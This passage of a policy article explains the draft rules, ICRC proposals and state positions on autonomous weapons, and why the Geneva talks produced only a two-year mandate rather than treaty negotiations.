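- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

This list includes most of the conditions that engineers and lawyers have recommended, but the wording is weaker than it looks. States "should" take these measures, whereas the draft prohibits outright the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. The draft gives no figures for area or time, so an army could decide that a whole province for two days was limited enough. A munition that destroys itself when its fuel runs out might satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could call off an attack.

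The draft would also allow a frozen recogniser. It recommends that states review the legality of any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets. This could include retraining, but states would judge for themselves what is significant.

Some of these details may no longer be in the text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. The chair's summary confirms that the text still contains the general requirement for human judgement and control but does not mention the limits on target type, area and time.

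### The Red Cross proposals

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states for firmer rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only if people could supervise them effectively and step in.

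Applying the various rules to three invented weapons makes the differences clearer.

| Rules | Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles, with a supervisor | Drone that selects individual soldiers, with a supervisor | Munition that looks for military lorries for an hour, with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after both reviews | Allowed after both reviews |
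| Senate committee's bill | Allowed | Apparently allowed after review | Probably not allowed |
| December 2025 draft | Allowed | Discouraged | Allowed if its effects are predictable and it can deactivate itself |
| ICRC proposals | Allowed if no civilians are nearby | Prohibited | Not allowed |

The rules hardly differ on the ship's gun, which many navies already have. They differ on weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can stop, and these are the cases in which a treaty would change what armies may do. The ICRC's proposals still create a problem for the supervised gun in a busy strait because, if strictly applied, they would force the crew to switch off automatic fire near a ferry while a missile was approaching.

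### Why was there no mandate for a treaty?

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted them to start negotiating a binding protocol and finish within a year. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the members decide by consensus, so a small minority can block a decision.

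The campaigners got only the two-year mandate, which leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

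Russia's main objection is that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm of attacks, and that the expert group should remain a place for discussion. Russia is right that the law already applies, but governments and lawyers still disagree about what it requires when a machine will choose the target after launch, and a treaty could settle that.

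The United States has long preferred non-binding commitments, such as its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It also opposes the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. This objection is reasonable for a shell, which nobody can supervise after firing. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for hours, because a treaty could demand more supervision of that weapon than of a shell.

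The compromise wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", avoids this dispute mainly by letting each state decide what is appropriate. The United States could claim that its directive already meets that standard, and Russia could claim that its own methods do too. If the expert group keeps the phrase without firm limits on targets, area and time, even a binding instrument might change little.

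States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russia's consent, but Russia has called discussing the issue in other forums counterproductive. If the main producers of autonomous weapons did not join, the treaty would not bind them, and the limits on their weapons would still depend largely on their own policies.
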